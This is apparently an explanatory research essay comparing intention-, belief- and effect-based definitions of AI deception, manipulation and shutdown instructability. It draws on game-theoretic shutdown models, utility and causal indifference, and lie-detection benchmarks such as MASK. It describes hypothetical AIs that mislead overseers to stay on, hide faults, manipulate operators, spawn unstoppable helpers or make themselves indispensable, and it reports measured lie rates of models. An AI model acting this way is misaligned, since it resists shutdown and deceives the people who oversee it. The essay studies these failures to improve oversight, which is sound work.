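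In the war game, always defending is deceptive when the signaller is weak, so the program rejects it. In the second game, the program rejects misreporting but can accept honest reports.

Without path-specific objectives or shielding, the signaller learned a deceptive policy in both games. Each method prevented this. Both led to the best honest policy in the war game, but only shielding did in the second game.

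Sahbane and colleagues call these results a proof of concept. Each game has only one step, the other player's policy never changes, and the best policies are simple enough to work out by hand. The program can check every setting only because there are so few. Sahbane and colleagues also do not know whether shielding reliably finds good policies in general.

The shutdown game shows why the first policy has to be safe. Suppose a developer mistakenly started with the policy of helping only when unaligned. As before, an unaligned AI that always helps does not intend to stay on if its policy is compared with that one. The program would therefore approve always helping, but would reject the same policy if the developer had started with the honest one.

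Shielding also covers less than cutting a path does. The program checks for deception about one chosen proposition, so a developer also worried about manipulation or shutdown would have to write further checks.

### Indifference to the shutdown instruction

Researchers tried to remove the intention to influence a shutdown instruction before they had a general theory of paths. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates the general problem with a robot that is supposed to give wristbands to adults at a concert and later serve drinks to people wearing them. The robot earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband, so it gives wristbands to everybody.

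One solution is to base the reward on whether a customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identity. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. But Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that this kind of solution doesn't suit cases where people need to control the agent through what actually happens. For example, a shutdown instruction has to work when an overseer gives it, regardless of what the overseer would have done under some default policy.

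Utility indifference instead compensates the AI for being told to shut down. Suppose its task is worth 10 if it continues, and shutting down properly is worth 0. The developer adds a compensation of 10 if the instruction comes. If p is the probability of the instruction, the AI expects:

- 10(1 − p) + (0 + 10)p = 10

Changing p makes no difference, so the AI has no reason to prevent the instruction or provoke it. If the compensation were 11, the AI would have a reason to provoke it. According to *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Soares and co-authors require that the AI have no incentive to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button. Once the instruction has come, the compensation no longer depends on what the AI does, so a penalty for continuing to run can still make it obey.

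The compensation has to account for the AI's whole plan. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that gives the AI the reward it would expect once it had reached a state where someone could press the button. Suppose a robot can get a reward of 8 on a route past its off switch or 10 on a route that avoids it. The compensation makes the robot indifferent to the switch on the first route, but it still takes the second because the reward is higher.

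Even with the right compensation, the AI plans as though no shutdown instruction will come, so it has no reason to look after equipment it needs only for shutting down, or to avoid creating other programs that will not stop. Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, addresses this by making the AI plan for both possibilities. The AI's score is the normal reward it would get if someone ensured that no instruction came, plus the shutdown reward it would get if someone ensured that one did.

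Suppose the AI can create a helper program that adds 1 to the value of its task. If the AI is then shut down, it loses 5 because the helper keeps running.

| | No helper | Helper |
|---|---|---|
| Normal reward if no instruction comes | 10 | 11 |
| Shutdown reward if the instruction comes | 0 | −5 |
| Score under utility indifference | 10 | 11 |
| Score under causal indifference | 10 | 6 |

Under utility indifference, creating the helper raises the compensation to 16, which cancels the penalty, so the AI creates it. Under causal indifference, the AI does not create the helper. Carey and Everitt classify causal indifference as a kind of path-specific objective because it blocks the path from the AI's earlier decision to the instruction.

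Neither method gives the AI a reason to keep the human informed. An AI that honestly reports a fault so that its operator will shut it down intends to influence the instruction. If training removes that intention, the AI gains nothing by reporting the fault, and it will stay silent if reporting interferes even slightly with its other goals.

An indifferent AI may also manipulate its operator for other reasons. In a counterexample by Carey and Everitt, manipulating the operator benefits the AI even if the instruction stays the same, and may stop the operator from requesting a shutdown they want. Under both methods, the AI manipulates the operator and then obeys whatever instruction it gets. The operator's average utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if the AI had shut down. To prove that the two methods satisfy versions of their definition, shutdown instructability, Carey and Everitt have to assume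 that an indifferent AI leaves the human able to ask for a shutdown when one is needed.

### Influence that remains

Removing an intention leaves in place any influence that the test does not classify as intended. In the variant of the shutdown game where the AI cares only about helping, there is no path from the human's decision to the AI's utility for a developer to cut, yet the AI still misleads the human whenever it is unaligned. Shielding would not help either, because the shielding program's check includes the same intention condition.

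Cutting a path can also turn intended deception into a side effect. Suppose the AI has its original payoffs plus a bonus of 3 for helping, so that it always helps, both to stay on and to get the bonus. Training with a path-specific objective then gives these scores:

| Human's decision during training | Always help | Honest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Always run the AI | 13 | 12.5 |
| Always shut it down | −7 | −7.5 |

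The AI still helps every time, and the human still runs unaligned AIs, believing they are aligned. But the AI now helps only for the bonus. An auditor who applied the test to its new objective would clear it of deception, manipulation and resisting shutdown, although its behaviour had not changed.

Shielding would reject this policy because the program applies the test to the AI's original utility, under which the AI also helps in order to stay on. But shielding would accept the policy if a second system were certain to vouch for any AI that did not help, since the AI's only reason to help would then be the bonus.

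Farquhar and colleagues recognise this limit, saying that their method makes an agent safe only if the delicate variables are "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm them. They tested the method in a simulation where users become more interested in whatever topics a recommender system shows them. Path-specific objectives slowed but did not stop the change in users' preferences, without much loss of accuracy. Even a system that chose topics at random changed preferences somewhat, and an accurate one changes them faster because it shows users the same topics more often.

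They add that stability is hard to prove and a matter of degree. In one of their examples, the content a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalise them. A recommender system with no incentive to change the user's views would still show that content, because it is what the user wants to see.

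## Defining dishonesty by belief instead of intention

An AI can keep misleading people after training has removed its intention to do so, and it then does not count as deceptive under the counterfactual test. One alternative is to ignore what the AI wants and call it dishonest if it asserts something it believes to be false.

### Whether liars must intend to deceive

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling another person something one believes to be false, intending them to believe it. The statement may turn out to be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade happens to be there. By the traditional definition the prisoner lied, although he did not deceive anyone about where his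 comrade was.

A belief-based definition of dishonesty does not require an intention to deceive. The main argument for dropping this requirement comes from bald-faced lies, which the speaker knows will fool no one. In an example from Thomas Carson, whose account of deception Ward and colleagues use, a student has openly bragged about cheating. The dean knows this but fears a lawsuit, and will punish him only if he confesses. The student knows that the dean knows, and denies cheating anyway. He seems to be lying, though he is not trying to deceive anyone.

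The counterfactual test gives the same result about what he intends. If the dean were going to let him off anyway, he would have no reason to deny cheating. Even if the dean were certain to believe him, he would have no reason to confess, because the dean punishes anyone who confesses. He therefore intends to escape punishment but does not intend to cause a false belief.

Defenders of the traditional definition can reply that people call this a lie only in a loose sense. Carson and several other philosophers conclude instead that lying does not require an intention to deceive. Carson does require that intention for deception, so he distinguishes lying from deceiving.

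A definition of dishonesty that ignores intention could cover jokes, novels and plays, which are full of statements that their writers believe to be false. The traditional definition excludes these because the writer does not intend anyone to believe them. A belief-based definition must exclude them some other way, usually by requiring an assertion, which is a statement that the speaker puts forward as true. It can be hard to tell whether someone has made an assertion. For example, a servant who tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home" may expect him to understand that she does not want to see him, so it is unclear whether the servant has asserted that she is out.

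The definition of a statement may also reintroduce intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a common definition in which making a statement involves intending the listener to think that one means the words in their standard sense. A researcher can avoid relying on this intention by deciding in advance which of a system's outputs count as assertions.

### Lies in language models

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, left intention out of their definition of lying because it is "not clearly defined" for language models. They count a model's answer as a lie if it is wrong and the model answers the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt. This definition separates lies from honest mistakes and requires only comparing two answers, which is much easier than applying the behavioural test for intention.

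The researchers asked for many of the lies in these experiments. When told to lie about the capital of France, GPT-3.5 answered "New York City". Whoever writes such a prompt expects a false answer, so the answer is not a lie by the traditional definition. But the answers resembled human lies in that they were usually plausible, and GPT-3.5 stood by them more than 80% of the time under further questioning, although nobody had told it to.

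Pacchiardi and colleagues also built a lie detector. It follows a suspected lie with a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions and uses the answers to estimate whether the model has just lied. They trained it on lies that GPT-3.5 was instructed to tell, but it also worked on other models, and on lies that a model told unprompted while playing a salesperson. This suggests that lies told for different reasons have something in common, which somewhat supports grouping them by belief. However, the models are old, and Pacchiardi and colleagues do not fully understand why the detector transfers so well.

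### The AI that says it is aligned

Suppose helping in the shutdown game amounts to stating "I am aligned", and not helping amounts to saying nothing. Suppose also that the AI believes what it observes about its own type, as Ward and colleagues assume when they discuss honesty in their 2022 paper. Then an unaligned AI that always helps asserts something it believes to be false.

This verdict does not depend on the AI's payoffs, the human's rule, a reference policy or what would have happened otherwise, so it stays the same in the cases that caused trouble for the intention test.

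| Case | Deception (2023 definition) | Asserts what it believes false |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI that wants to stay on | Yes | Yes |
| Unaligned AI that is indifferent to shutdown | No | Yes |
| Unaligned AI that earns a bonus for helping, with a second system certain to vouch for it | No | Yes |
| Each of three AIs that report a faulty machine as safe | No | Yes |
| Seller who announces a genuine discount | Yes | No |
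| Doctor whose patient overhears | No | No |

In the last case, comparing statements with beliefs distinguishes the doctor from the indifferent AI, because what the doctor said was true. The intention test could not distinguish them, even with indirect intent added.

An auditor can't learn an AI's aims from the belief-based verdict, but would still need to know them to predict how the AI will respond if the human's rule changes.

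Treating help as a statement is also a substantial assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a statement needs conventional signs, so a man who wears a police uniform to pass as an officer is not lying. Helping seems closer to wearing the uniform than to making a claim. But by convention, even silence can be a statement. In a 1987 California case, a prospective juror was guilty of perjury because staying silent and not raising his hand counted as answering "no".

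The choice of convention can change whether an AI counts as dishonest. In the game's other equilibrium, the AI never helps. If not helping counts as saying nothing, this AI is never dishonest, but if it counts as saying "I am not aligned", the AI is dishonest whenever it is aligned.

### Misleading truths and omissions

People can mislead each other without saying anything false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this kind of statement a palter.

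An AI could do the same. Suppose an unaligned AI truthfully says "I passed all my safety tests", and the human runs any AI that says so. If the payoffs are the same as in the original shutdown game, the calculation is the same. The AI intends to stay on and the human wrongly takes it to be aligned, so it deceives them by the 2023 definition but is honest by the belief-based one.

Some philosophers would call Mary's reply a lie because she meant to deceive John, but that makes the definition depend on intention again. It seems hard to cover her reply without intention, because she and the doctor both say something true while knowing that a listener will draw a false conclusion. The main difference is that Mary is trying to produce that conclusion. A definition based on effects, such as the one in *AI Deception*, is another way to cover misleading truths.

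Defining dishonesty by belief also leaves a gap for omissions. In an example from Ward and colleagues, an AI can pass on or withhold an intelligence report that it has not read. The human wants to launch a nuclear strike only if the report predicts an attack, and gains 1 for the right decision and loses 1 for the wrong one. The AI wants to prevent any launch, and gains 1 if there is no launch and loses 1 if there is.

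Suppose the report has a 30% chance of predicting an attack. If the AI passes it on, the human launches 30% of the time, so the AI averages 0.4 and the human averages 1. If the AI withholds it, the human never launches, so the AI averages 1 and the human averages 0.4. The AI is not dishonest, because it has asserted nothing and does not know what the report contains. But by the intention test, it withholds the report to prevent the launch that would follow if the report predicted an attack. When the report does predict one, the human acts as though no attack is coming, which the AI does not believe, so the 2023 definition counts this as deception.

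A rule against asserting falsehoods does even less to prevent manipulation or resistance to shutdown. Someone who talks about real plane crashes to stop a friend from taking a flight obeys the rule, and so does a coffee robot that silently resists being switched off. In Carey and Everitt's model, the AI's decision before the shutdown instruction can be any action, but the rule covers only assertions.

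It can still be valuable within that range. If the AI in the shutdown game could claim to be aligned only when it believed it was, it would in effect follow the honest policy, which is best for the human.

### Not believing and believing false

Ward and colleagues warn that an AI could satisfy such a definition of honesty and still deceive people by manipulating its own beliefs. For example, an AI in the shutdown game might choose not to find out whether it is aligned. It would then think there was a 50% chance that it was aligned, and could say "I am aligned" without believing this to be false.

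Whether this AI is dishonest depends on a small difference in wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes one version of the traditional definition in which the liar "does not believe" the statement, and a stricter version in which the liar believes it to be false. It adopts the stricter one. The two versions give different results for a beggar who has no children but says that all his children need medical attention. If he thinks the sentence is neither true nor false, he does not believe it, but he does not believe it to be false either.

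The two standards also differ on speakers who do not care whether what they say is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called such speech bullshit. A language model that makes up a statistic may have no view about the real figure, in which case it asserts something it does not believe, but not something it believes to be false. The wider standard covers this model and the AI that avoids learning its type. But it also covers someone who gives a requested best guess without believing it, unless they make clear that they are guessing.

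The difference matters even more when beliefs are inferred from how an agent's behaviour responds to the facts, as in the counterfactual belief test that Ward and colleagues use in their definition of deception. Under this test, an AI that always says it is aligned, as in the original shutdown game, counts as believing neither that it is aligned nor that it is unaligned.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the oddity. To show that a weak signaller who always defends is deceptive, they need to establish that it does not believe it is strong, but they write that it does not believe it is weak. This may be a slip, but both claims are correct under the test.

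For a definition of dishonesty, the result is serious. The table shows the verdict on an AI that always says it is aligned.

| How we determine the AI's belief | AI's type | Asserts what it believes false | Asserts what it does not believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it observes | Aligned | No | No |
| What it observes | Unaligned | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual belief test | Aligned | No | Yes |
| Counterfactual belief test | Unaligned | No | Yes |

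With the counterfactual test, this AI never counts as dishonest under the stricter standard, but under the wider one it counts as dishonest even when it truthfully reports something it has observed.

If an AI says it is aligned when it is unaligned, but not when it is aligned, it does respond to its type. When unaligned, it believes it is unaligned, so the stricter standard counts its claim as dishonest. An AI can therefore avoid being counted as dishonest by also making the claim when it is aligned.

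One remedy is to infer the AI's belief from another of its decisions. Suppose the AI also makes a bet, which the human never sees, on its own type and gains 1 if it is right. It will bet correctly, so its bet depends on its type. Judged by the bet, an unaligned AI believes that it is unaligned, so its claim to be aligned is dishonest.

But different decisions by the same agent may point to conflicting beliefs. The defence lawyer who accepts in court that her client is innocent might still refuse to lend him money. Someone using this remedy has to choose which decision shows what the agent really believes. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's beliefs may be impossible to identify from its behaviour.

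### Comparing a model's statements with its beliefs

For language models, the usual choice is what the model says when it has no apparent reason to lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test on this idea with 1,500 examples. Each example concerns a fact that a researcher can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

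1. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to make a false statement, for instance while writing a press statement for an organisation.
2. In separate conversations, the model answers a neutral question about the same fact three times. If the fact has a yes-or-no answer, it also answers two indirect questions. Consistent answers count as its belief.
3. Another language model works out which answer each response gives, and a program compares the statement with the belief.

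The comparison does not use the true answer, so a model can lie by saying something true, as the prisoner does in Sartre's story. Pacchiardi and colleagues would not count this as a lie, because they require the answer to be wrong.

Ren and colleagues define lying as requiring an intention to deceive, but their test does not check for one. They chose realistic situations in which someone might use a false statement to deceive others, and they treat the intention as part of the situation. This leaves unclear whose intention it is. A model that writes a false press statement may only be following instructions, with the readers' false belief as a side effect. The test still counts the statement as a lie, so in practice it is a belief-based measure.

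The table gives results for five of the 30 models, all from early 2025 or before. In the remaining cases, the model evaded the question or had no consistent belief.

| Model | Lied | Explicitly honest | Lied at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% | 21.6% | 44.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 42.1% |
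| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 35.8% |

These figures do not measure how often the models lie in ordinary use. One criterion for keeping an example was that an AI had given a dishonest response to it, so the examples overrepresent situations in which models lie.

The main honesty score is the percentage of examples in which the model does not lie, so a model can raise its score by evading questions. Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored similarly, although Claude was openly honest more than twice as often. Ren and colleagues deliberately exclude deception that works by withholding information. Researchers have since used the benchmark in work on making models more honest, including *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025).

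A model without a consistent belief also cannot lie in this test. This partly explains why Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied least. It was right about only 23.0% of the facts, so it often had no belief to contradict. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but less honest. When Ren and colleagues removed the examples where a model had no belief, the link between computing power and dishonesty weakened but remained. When they also counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten attempts, they found no link.

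Because of its rule about consistent beliefs, the test uses the stricter standard, under which a model lies only if it asserts something it believes to be false. One category of examples checks whether models invent statistics. A model that makes up a number without any belief about the true one does not count as lying, though it would count as dishonest under the wider standard.

Ren and colleagues compared their method's automatic labels with human labels on 150 examples, and the two matched 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether its statements had been true, in a way meant to remove the pressure to lie. Its answers agreed with the method in 83.6% of the cases where the method had found it honest or dishonest. This is useful support, but it also depends on what the model says when it seems to have no reason to lie.

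They also tried to explain why some models lie more than others. They estimated from each model's stated preferences how much it valued honest outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet, over dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. Models that valued honesty more tended to lie less. This fits the idea that models lie when other goals outweigh honesty, but it does not show what a model was trying to achieve with any particular lie.

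The neutral question works best for facts that a model has no reason to hide. An unaligned AI that wanted to stay on might also claim to be aligned when asked neutrally, since its answer could reach the human who decides whether to shut it down. Its statement under pressure would then match its recorded belief, and the test would classify the AI as honest but mistaken. Like the counterfactual belief test, this test misses a lie that the AI tells in every context.

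## Defining deception and control by effects

An auditor applying a definition based on intention or belief has to know why an AI acted or what it believed. Definitions based on effects require neither. They concern how an AI's behaviour affects people, such as whether someone can still stop the AI or ends up with a false belief.

### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt model shutdown as a chain of five variables. The AI's first decision covers everything it does before the human gives an instruction. The human then either asks for a shutdown (H = 0) or does not (H = 1). The AI's second decision is whether to obey, which affects whether it shuts down (S = 0). The last variable, U, is the human's utility, where 0 is neutral.

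An AI is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: the AI is certain to shut down if told to, or P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
- Vigilance: the human is certain to ask for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would otherwise expect to do worse than if the AI shut down.
- Caution: shutting the AI down would give the human an expected utility of at least 0.

The word "do" marks an intervention, which here sets the instruction to "shut down" whatever the human would have said.

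Vigilance is a property of the human, but the AI has to ensure it because the AI's first decision could distract or mislead the human. The human's expectations are calculated from the AI's actual policy and the information the human has. A human who always asks for a shutdown is vigilant, though better information would let them ask less often.

Caution prevents an AI from making itself indispensable. Suppose an AI takes over a town's power supply. The residents get −2 while it runs, but they would get −10 if it stopped. The AI would obey a request to stop, but a vigilant operator would not make one. The AI meets the first two conditions but not the third, caution.

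Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable AI gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. The argument considers each thing the human might know when giving the instruction. If they are certain to ask for a shutdown, the AI obeys, and they do exactly as well as with a shutdown. If they are not certain to ask, vigilance implies that they expect to do at least as well as with a shutdown. Averaging over everything the human might know, and then applying caution, gives:

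- E(U) ≥ E(U if the AI shuts down) ≥ 0

The definition does not include the AI's own utility, so it makes no difference whether the AI influences the human on purpose or as a side effect.

This gives a better result for the AI that reports its faults, which failed the broad reconstruction of shutdown compliance because it intends its reports to bring about a shutdown. Suppose the human has the same payoffs as the AI. If the AI reports every fault, the human asks for a shutdown exactly when they need one. If it never reports any, the human lets it run, with an average payoff of −0.5, and is not vigilant. So an obedient AI is shutdown instructable if it reports its faults, but not if it hides them.

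### Motives and idle backups

An AI's motive for staying on doesn't affect whether it has obeyed. If a coffee robot keeps going after someone tells it to stop, it has failed to obey, whether it wants to finish its task or has no goal at all.

Defining obedience by effects also counts an AI as disobedient when it ignores a shutdown request but a backup would have restarted it anyway. Suppose an AI earns a bonus for ignoring the request, and a second program would restart it if it stopped. By the intention test, the AI does not intend to stay on, because it would stay on anyway. But if we set the instruction to "shut down", the AI is still running afterwards, so it is not obedient.

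An AI that tried to stop would fail the condition too, because the second program would restart it. A robot with a rusted switch would also fail, although it doesn't resist shutdown. The condition tests whether a person can stop the machine, which is what an operator needs to know, but it does not identify who or what is to blame if they can't.

An AI can also count as obedient only because a human can override it. In Carey and Everitt's model, the human may be able to override the AI's second decision and shut it down. If the override always works, an AI that resists every shutdown still counts as obedient. An intention-based definition would count its attempts against it.

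Because obedience involves an intervention, it also covers instructions that the human never gives. Carey and Everitt define a weaker version of shutdown instructability, in which the AI only has to obey the requests it receives. An AI that would ignore a shutdown request could meet this version if its operator never has reason to make one, but it would fail the full version.

### Testing without intent

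Carey and Everitt acknowledge that definitions based on intent have some intuitive appeal, but they prefer a behavioural one because it is easier to test. It requires no access to the AI's internals and no assumptions about its design, such as that it maximises utility. Avoiding such assumptions matters for language models, which do not always use their full abilities to pursue a goal. A model that acts irrationally may give a misleading result on the behavioural test for intention, but a tester can still tell it to stop and see whether it does.

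This argument works best for obedience, although tests can reveal failures to obey but cannot establish that the AI is certain to obey in every situation. Vigilance and caution are harder to test because both depend on the human's true utility function, which nobody can infer from the AI's behaviour.

The same difficulty affects the algorithm that Carey and Everitt propose, which chooses the policy with the highest reward among those that meet all three conditions. They admit that applying it directly would require the human's utility function, and that anyone who had this function could just build an AI to maximise it. They suggest approximations instead. To help the human stay vigilant, AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan, and a penalty for large or irreversible effects could make an AI more cautious. Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods to fall short, since the definition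 requires the human to be vigilant with probability 1.

Defining obedience also requires defining shutdown. Unplugging a simple machine is enough, but unplugging an AI may be dangerous if it controls an electricity network, and achieves little if it has passed its work to other programs.

### Shutdown alignment and non-obstruction

An AI could also shut down when it should without waiting for instructions. Carey and Everitt call an AI shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever the human, given what they know, would expect to do worse if it kept running. This needs less supervision, since the AI can work out what the human wants. A shutdown aligned AI that is also cautious gives the human an expected utility of at least 0, by almost the same proof.

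Every shutdown instructable AI is shutdown aligned, but the reverse is not true. Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot that can manipulate its user and can obey or disobey a request to stop. Suppose half of its users gain 1 from talking to it and half lose 1, and manipulation makes each user ask for the opposite of what they want. If the chatbot manipulates its users and then does the opposite of what they ask, it talks to those who enjoy it and stops for those who don't. The average gain is 1/2, the same as if it had obeyed them without manipulating them.

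The difference appears if the users come to care only about whether the chatbot obeys them. It still disobeys, which in Carey and Everitt's calculation gives them −1, compared with 0 if it had shut down.

Alexander Turner proposed a test of this kind, called non-obstruction. An AI is non-obstructive over a given range of changes in what people want and how they act if, after any of those changes, people would do at least as well with the AI as they would if it were shut down. Turner suggested that non-obstruction is a reason to want corrigible systems, and another researcher, Michael Dennis, suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve it.

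Carey and Everitt partly confirm this. They prove that an AI is non-obstructive for every change that does not make the human less vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. Obedience is required because, if an AI would disobey in even one situation, there is a possible human who asks for a shutdown there and for whom disobedience is extremely harmful. Caution is not required, so an AI that has made itself indispensable can still be non-obstructive.

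### Manipulation that the definition allows

Soares and co-authors ban attempts to manipulate or deceive programmers, and shutdown instructability only partly replaces that ban. Carey and Everitt mainly worry about an AI that avoids shutdown through threats, deception or withholding information. They say a cautious AI that ensures vigilance cannot influence the human in these ways.

They admit that the AI can still manipulate people about other matters, such as their mood, preferences or instructions on anything except shutdown, though it would have to do enough good to compensate. In their example, an AI cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. An AI might even manipulate someone into being vigilant.

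The definition also describes an AI together with a particular human. The same program could be shutdown instructable with a careful operator but not with a tired one who overlooks its faults. An intention-based definition depends less on the operator if it uses the AI's own model, because an AI that doesn't know the operator is tired has the same intentions in both cases.

### Incentives to deceive

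In their 2022 paper, Ward and colleagues define deception by its effect on someone's decision. They start from an equilibrium and define three incentives:

- Influence: there is a policy that would be worse for the AI, given how the others now behave, and the human's decision would be different if the AI followed it and the others responded as well as they could.
- Signalling: the AI has an incentive to influence the human's decision, but would have none if the human could observe a certain fact.
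- Deception: the AI has an incentive to signal that fact, and the human decides differently from how they would if they could observe it.

In the shutdown game, the AI always helps and the human runs every AI. If the AI followed the honest policy of helping only when aligned, the human would run only the AIs that help and shut down the unaligned ones. That would be worse for the AI, so it has an incentive to influence the human's decision. It also has an incentive to signal, because its actions would not affect the decision if the human could see whether it was aligned. It has an incentive to deceive because the human runs unaligned AIs that they would otherwise shut down.

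The word "incentive" is slightly misleading, because the definition does not require the AI to gain anything from the human's decision. The AI that cares only about helping also has all three incentives, by the same calculation.

Ward and colleagues illustrate this kind of side effect with an example adapted from Paul Christiano. An AI knows whether a diamond is in a vault. It can report this plainly or give a prediction in coordinates too precise for any human to understand, and it gets 1 point only for the precise prediction. The human sees the report, guesses whether the diamond is there, and gets 1 point for being right.

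The AI always gives the coordinates, and the human is right half the time. If the AI reported plainly, the human would always be right, so the AI has an incentive to influence the guess. If the human could see into the vault, the AI's report would make no difference. By this definition, the AI has an incentive to deceive the human about the diamond, even though the guess does not affect its reward and its report was accurate.

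Most people would probably say the AI failed to inform the human. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers many situations and call this both a strength and a weakness. Ruling out so many situations gives high assurance, but the definition describes less precisely what an AI is doing.

They also prove that, if an AI affects someone's utility only through that person's decision, the person does best when the AI is truthful. They call a policy truthful if people act as though they had seen the fact themselves. The honest submarine fails this standard because noise sometimes reverses its message. Babbling would be worse for the signaller and would change the other submarine's course, and a submarine that could see the mines would need no message. The effects-based definition therefore wrongly gives the honest submarine an incentive to deceive, a mistake that the intention test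 avoids.

The definition can also miss a lie. Suppose a seller falsely tells a shopper that an imported product is local, and also offers a discount without which she would never buy it. Even if she could see where the product came from, he could influence her decision by withholding the discount. Under the definition, he therefore has no incentive to signal the product's origin, and so none to deceive her about it. Ward and colleagues explain that when influence serves two purposes like this, it is unclear how to separate them without modelling beliefs explicitly.

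### When a backup removes the incentive

In the shutdown game with a bonus for helping, the AI passes the intention test if a second system would vouch for any AI that did not help, because the AI would then stay on no matter what it did.

The AI still has an incentive to influence the human only if the human can change their rule in response to the AI's policy. If the rule stays fixed, the human runs every AI whatever its policy, so there is no influence. But the 2022 definition lets the other players adapt. If the AI followed the honest policy, the human would realise that only unaligned AIs fail to help, and would ignore the second system and shut those AIs down. The AI therefore has an incentive to influence and deceive the human.

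Suppose that, instead of vouching, the second system secretly imitates help whenever the AI does not help. The human sees help every time and learns nothing from it. Running every AI therefore remains one of the human's best responses whatever the AI does, so the incentive disappears even if the human can choose a new response.

| Second system | Human keeps the same rule | Human may respond anew |
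|---|---|---|
| None | Influence | Influence |
| Openly vouches for AIs that do not help | No influence | Influence |
| Secretly imitates help | No influence | No influence |

Letting people respond anew therefore handles a backup that they can see through, but not one that hides the evidence. It also assumes that they know the AI's new policy, which is plausible for an operator who has watched the AI for months. An operator who meets an AI only once cannot tell that its policy has changed, so keeping the operator's rule fixed is more realistic. Ward and colleagues' 2024 test for intention covers a single agent, so everyone else's rule stays fixed.

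### Patterns of false belief

The 2023 survey *AI Deception* defines deception less formally, as regular patterns of behaviour that tend to create false beliefs and result from optimising for something other than truth.

Some of the survey's examples would count as deception under almost any definition. CICERO, an AI that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised to defend England. A less clear example is that language models tend to repeat common misconceptions from their training data, such as the claim that knuckle-cracking may cause arthritis. The survey calls this a form of deception, although a model that only imitates text may gain nothing from its readers' mistakes.

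This definition covers the AI that cares only about helping, because pursuing its reward regularly leads it to mislead the human. It excludes the submarine whose honest message gets reversed, because its signals are meant to be truthful.

Without the requirement about optimisation, any source of repeated mistakes would count as deceptive. But the requirement may not exclude many AI systems, because developers train almost all of them for something other than truth, such as approval, sales or predicting the next word. It also brings back a question about purpose, though about the purpose of the training rather than the AI's own.

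The survey suggests that what matters for reducing risk is whether people would call the behaviour deceptive if a human did it. This test also involves intention, because people often judge whether someone was deceptive by what that person was trying to do.

### Hidden influence

Some definitions of manipulation require it to be covert. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards a hidden objective. It measures the effect by how far people's beliefs shift towards that objective.

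In its main experiment, 488 people asked an AI agent for advice without knowing that it was pursuing a harmful objective. Some used an interface that pointed out the agent's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives, and their beliefs shifted 78% less than those of people without it.

About a fifth of the shift remained among people whom the interface had warned. If manipulation has to be covert, it is unclear whether the agent was still manipulating them. Measuring belief shift also doesn't distinguish manipulation from good advice, which changes beliefs too. The researchers could interpret the shift because they had chosen the agent's objective, whereas an auditor doesn't choose an ordinary chatbot's objective.

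*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* argues that hidden influence is both too broad and too narrow as a criterion. It is too broad because people make many decisions through mental processes they don't notice, and influencing those processes is often legitimate. It is too narrow because people can know that someone is manipulating them. For example, an estate agent may bake cookies before a viewing to make the house smell homely, and buyers may see why. Customers will also know when a company makes a subscription tiresome to cancel.

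A definition that requires something to stay hidden must also specify what. If it is how the message was produced, any unlabelled AI-written text would be manipulative. The paper objects on moral grounds too. If exposing manipulation were enough to end it, people might expect more vigilance from victims instead of regulating the manipulators.

The paper also gives a reason not to define deception by an intention to trick people. A website owner may use software that tries several designs and keeps the one with the most sales. That design may mislead customers even though the owner never intended it to. A definition based on effects could cover this case, as long as it did not depend on the customers failing to notice.

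### Harm

Harm is another possible criterion. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) examines an amendment to the AI Act that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, before the final law. The amendment would have banned certain techniques that have "the objective to or the effect of" materially distorting someone's behaviour. To be banned, a technique would have had to impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be likely to cause significant harm.

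The wording lets a regulator act on effects alone in one respect, but the regulator still has to show a purpose unless the technique is subliminal, because any other technique must be "purposefully manipulative or deceptive".

The requirement about what the person would otherwise have decided has the same weakness as the intention test. If two chatbots each urge a customer to take out a ruinous loan, and either alone would have persuaded them, then neither led the customer to a decision they would not otherwise have made. A definition that leaves out intention still has this problem of overdetermination if it requires a but-for cause.

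Franklin and colleagues object that the amendment covers only behaviour. They want the law to cover preferences too, because a system might change someone's preferences now and affect their behaviour much later. They regard covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but warn that it fails for guilt trips because people often recognise them.

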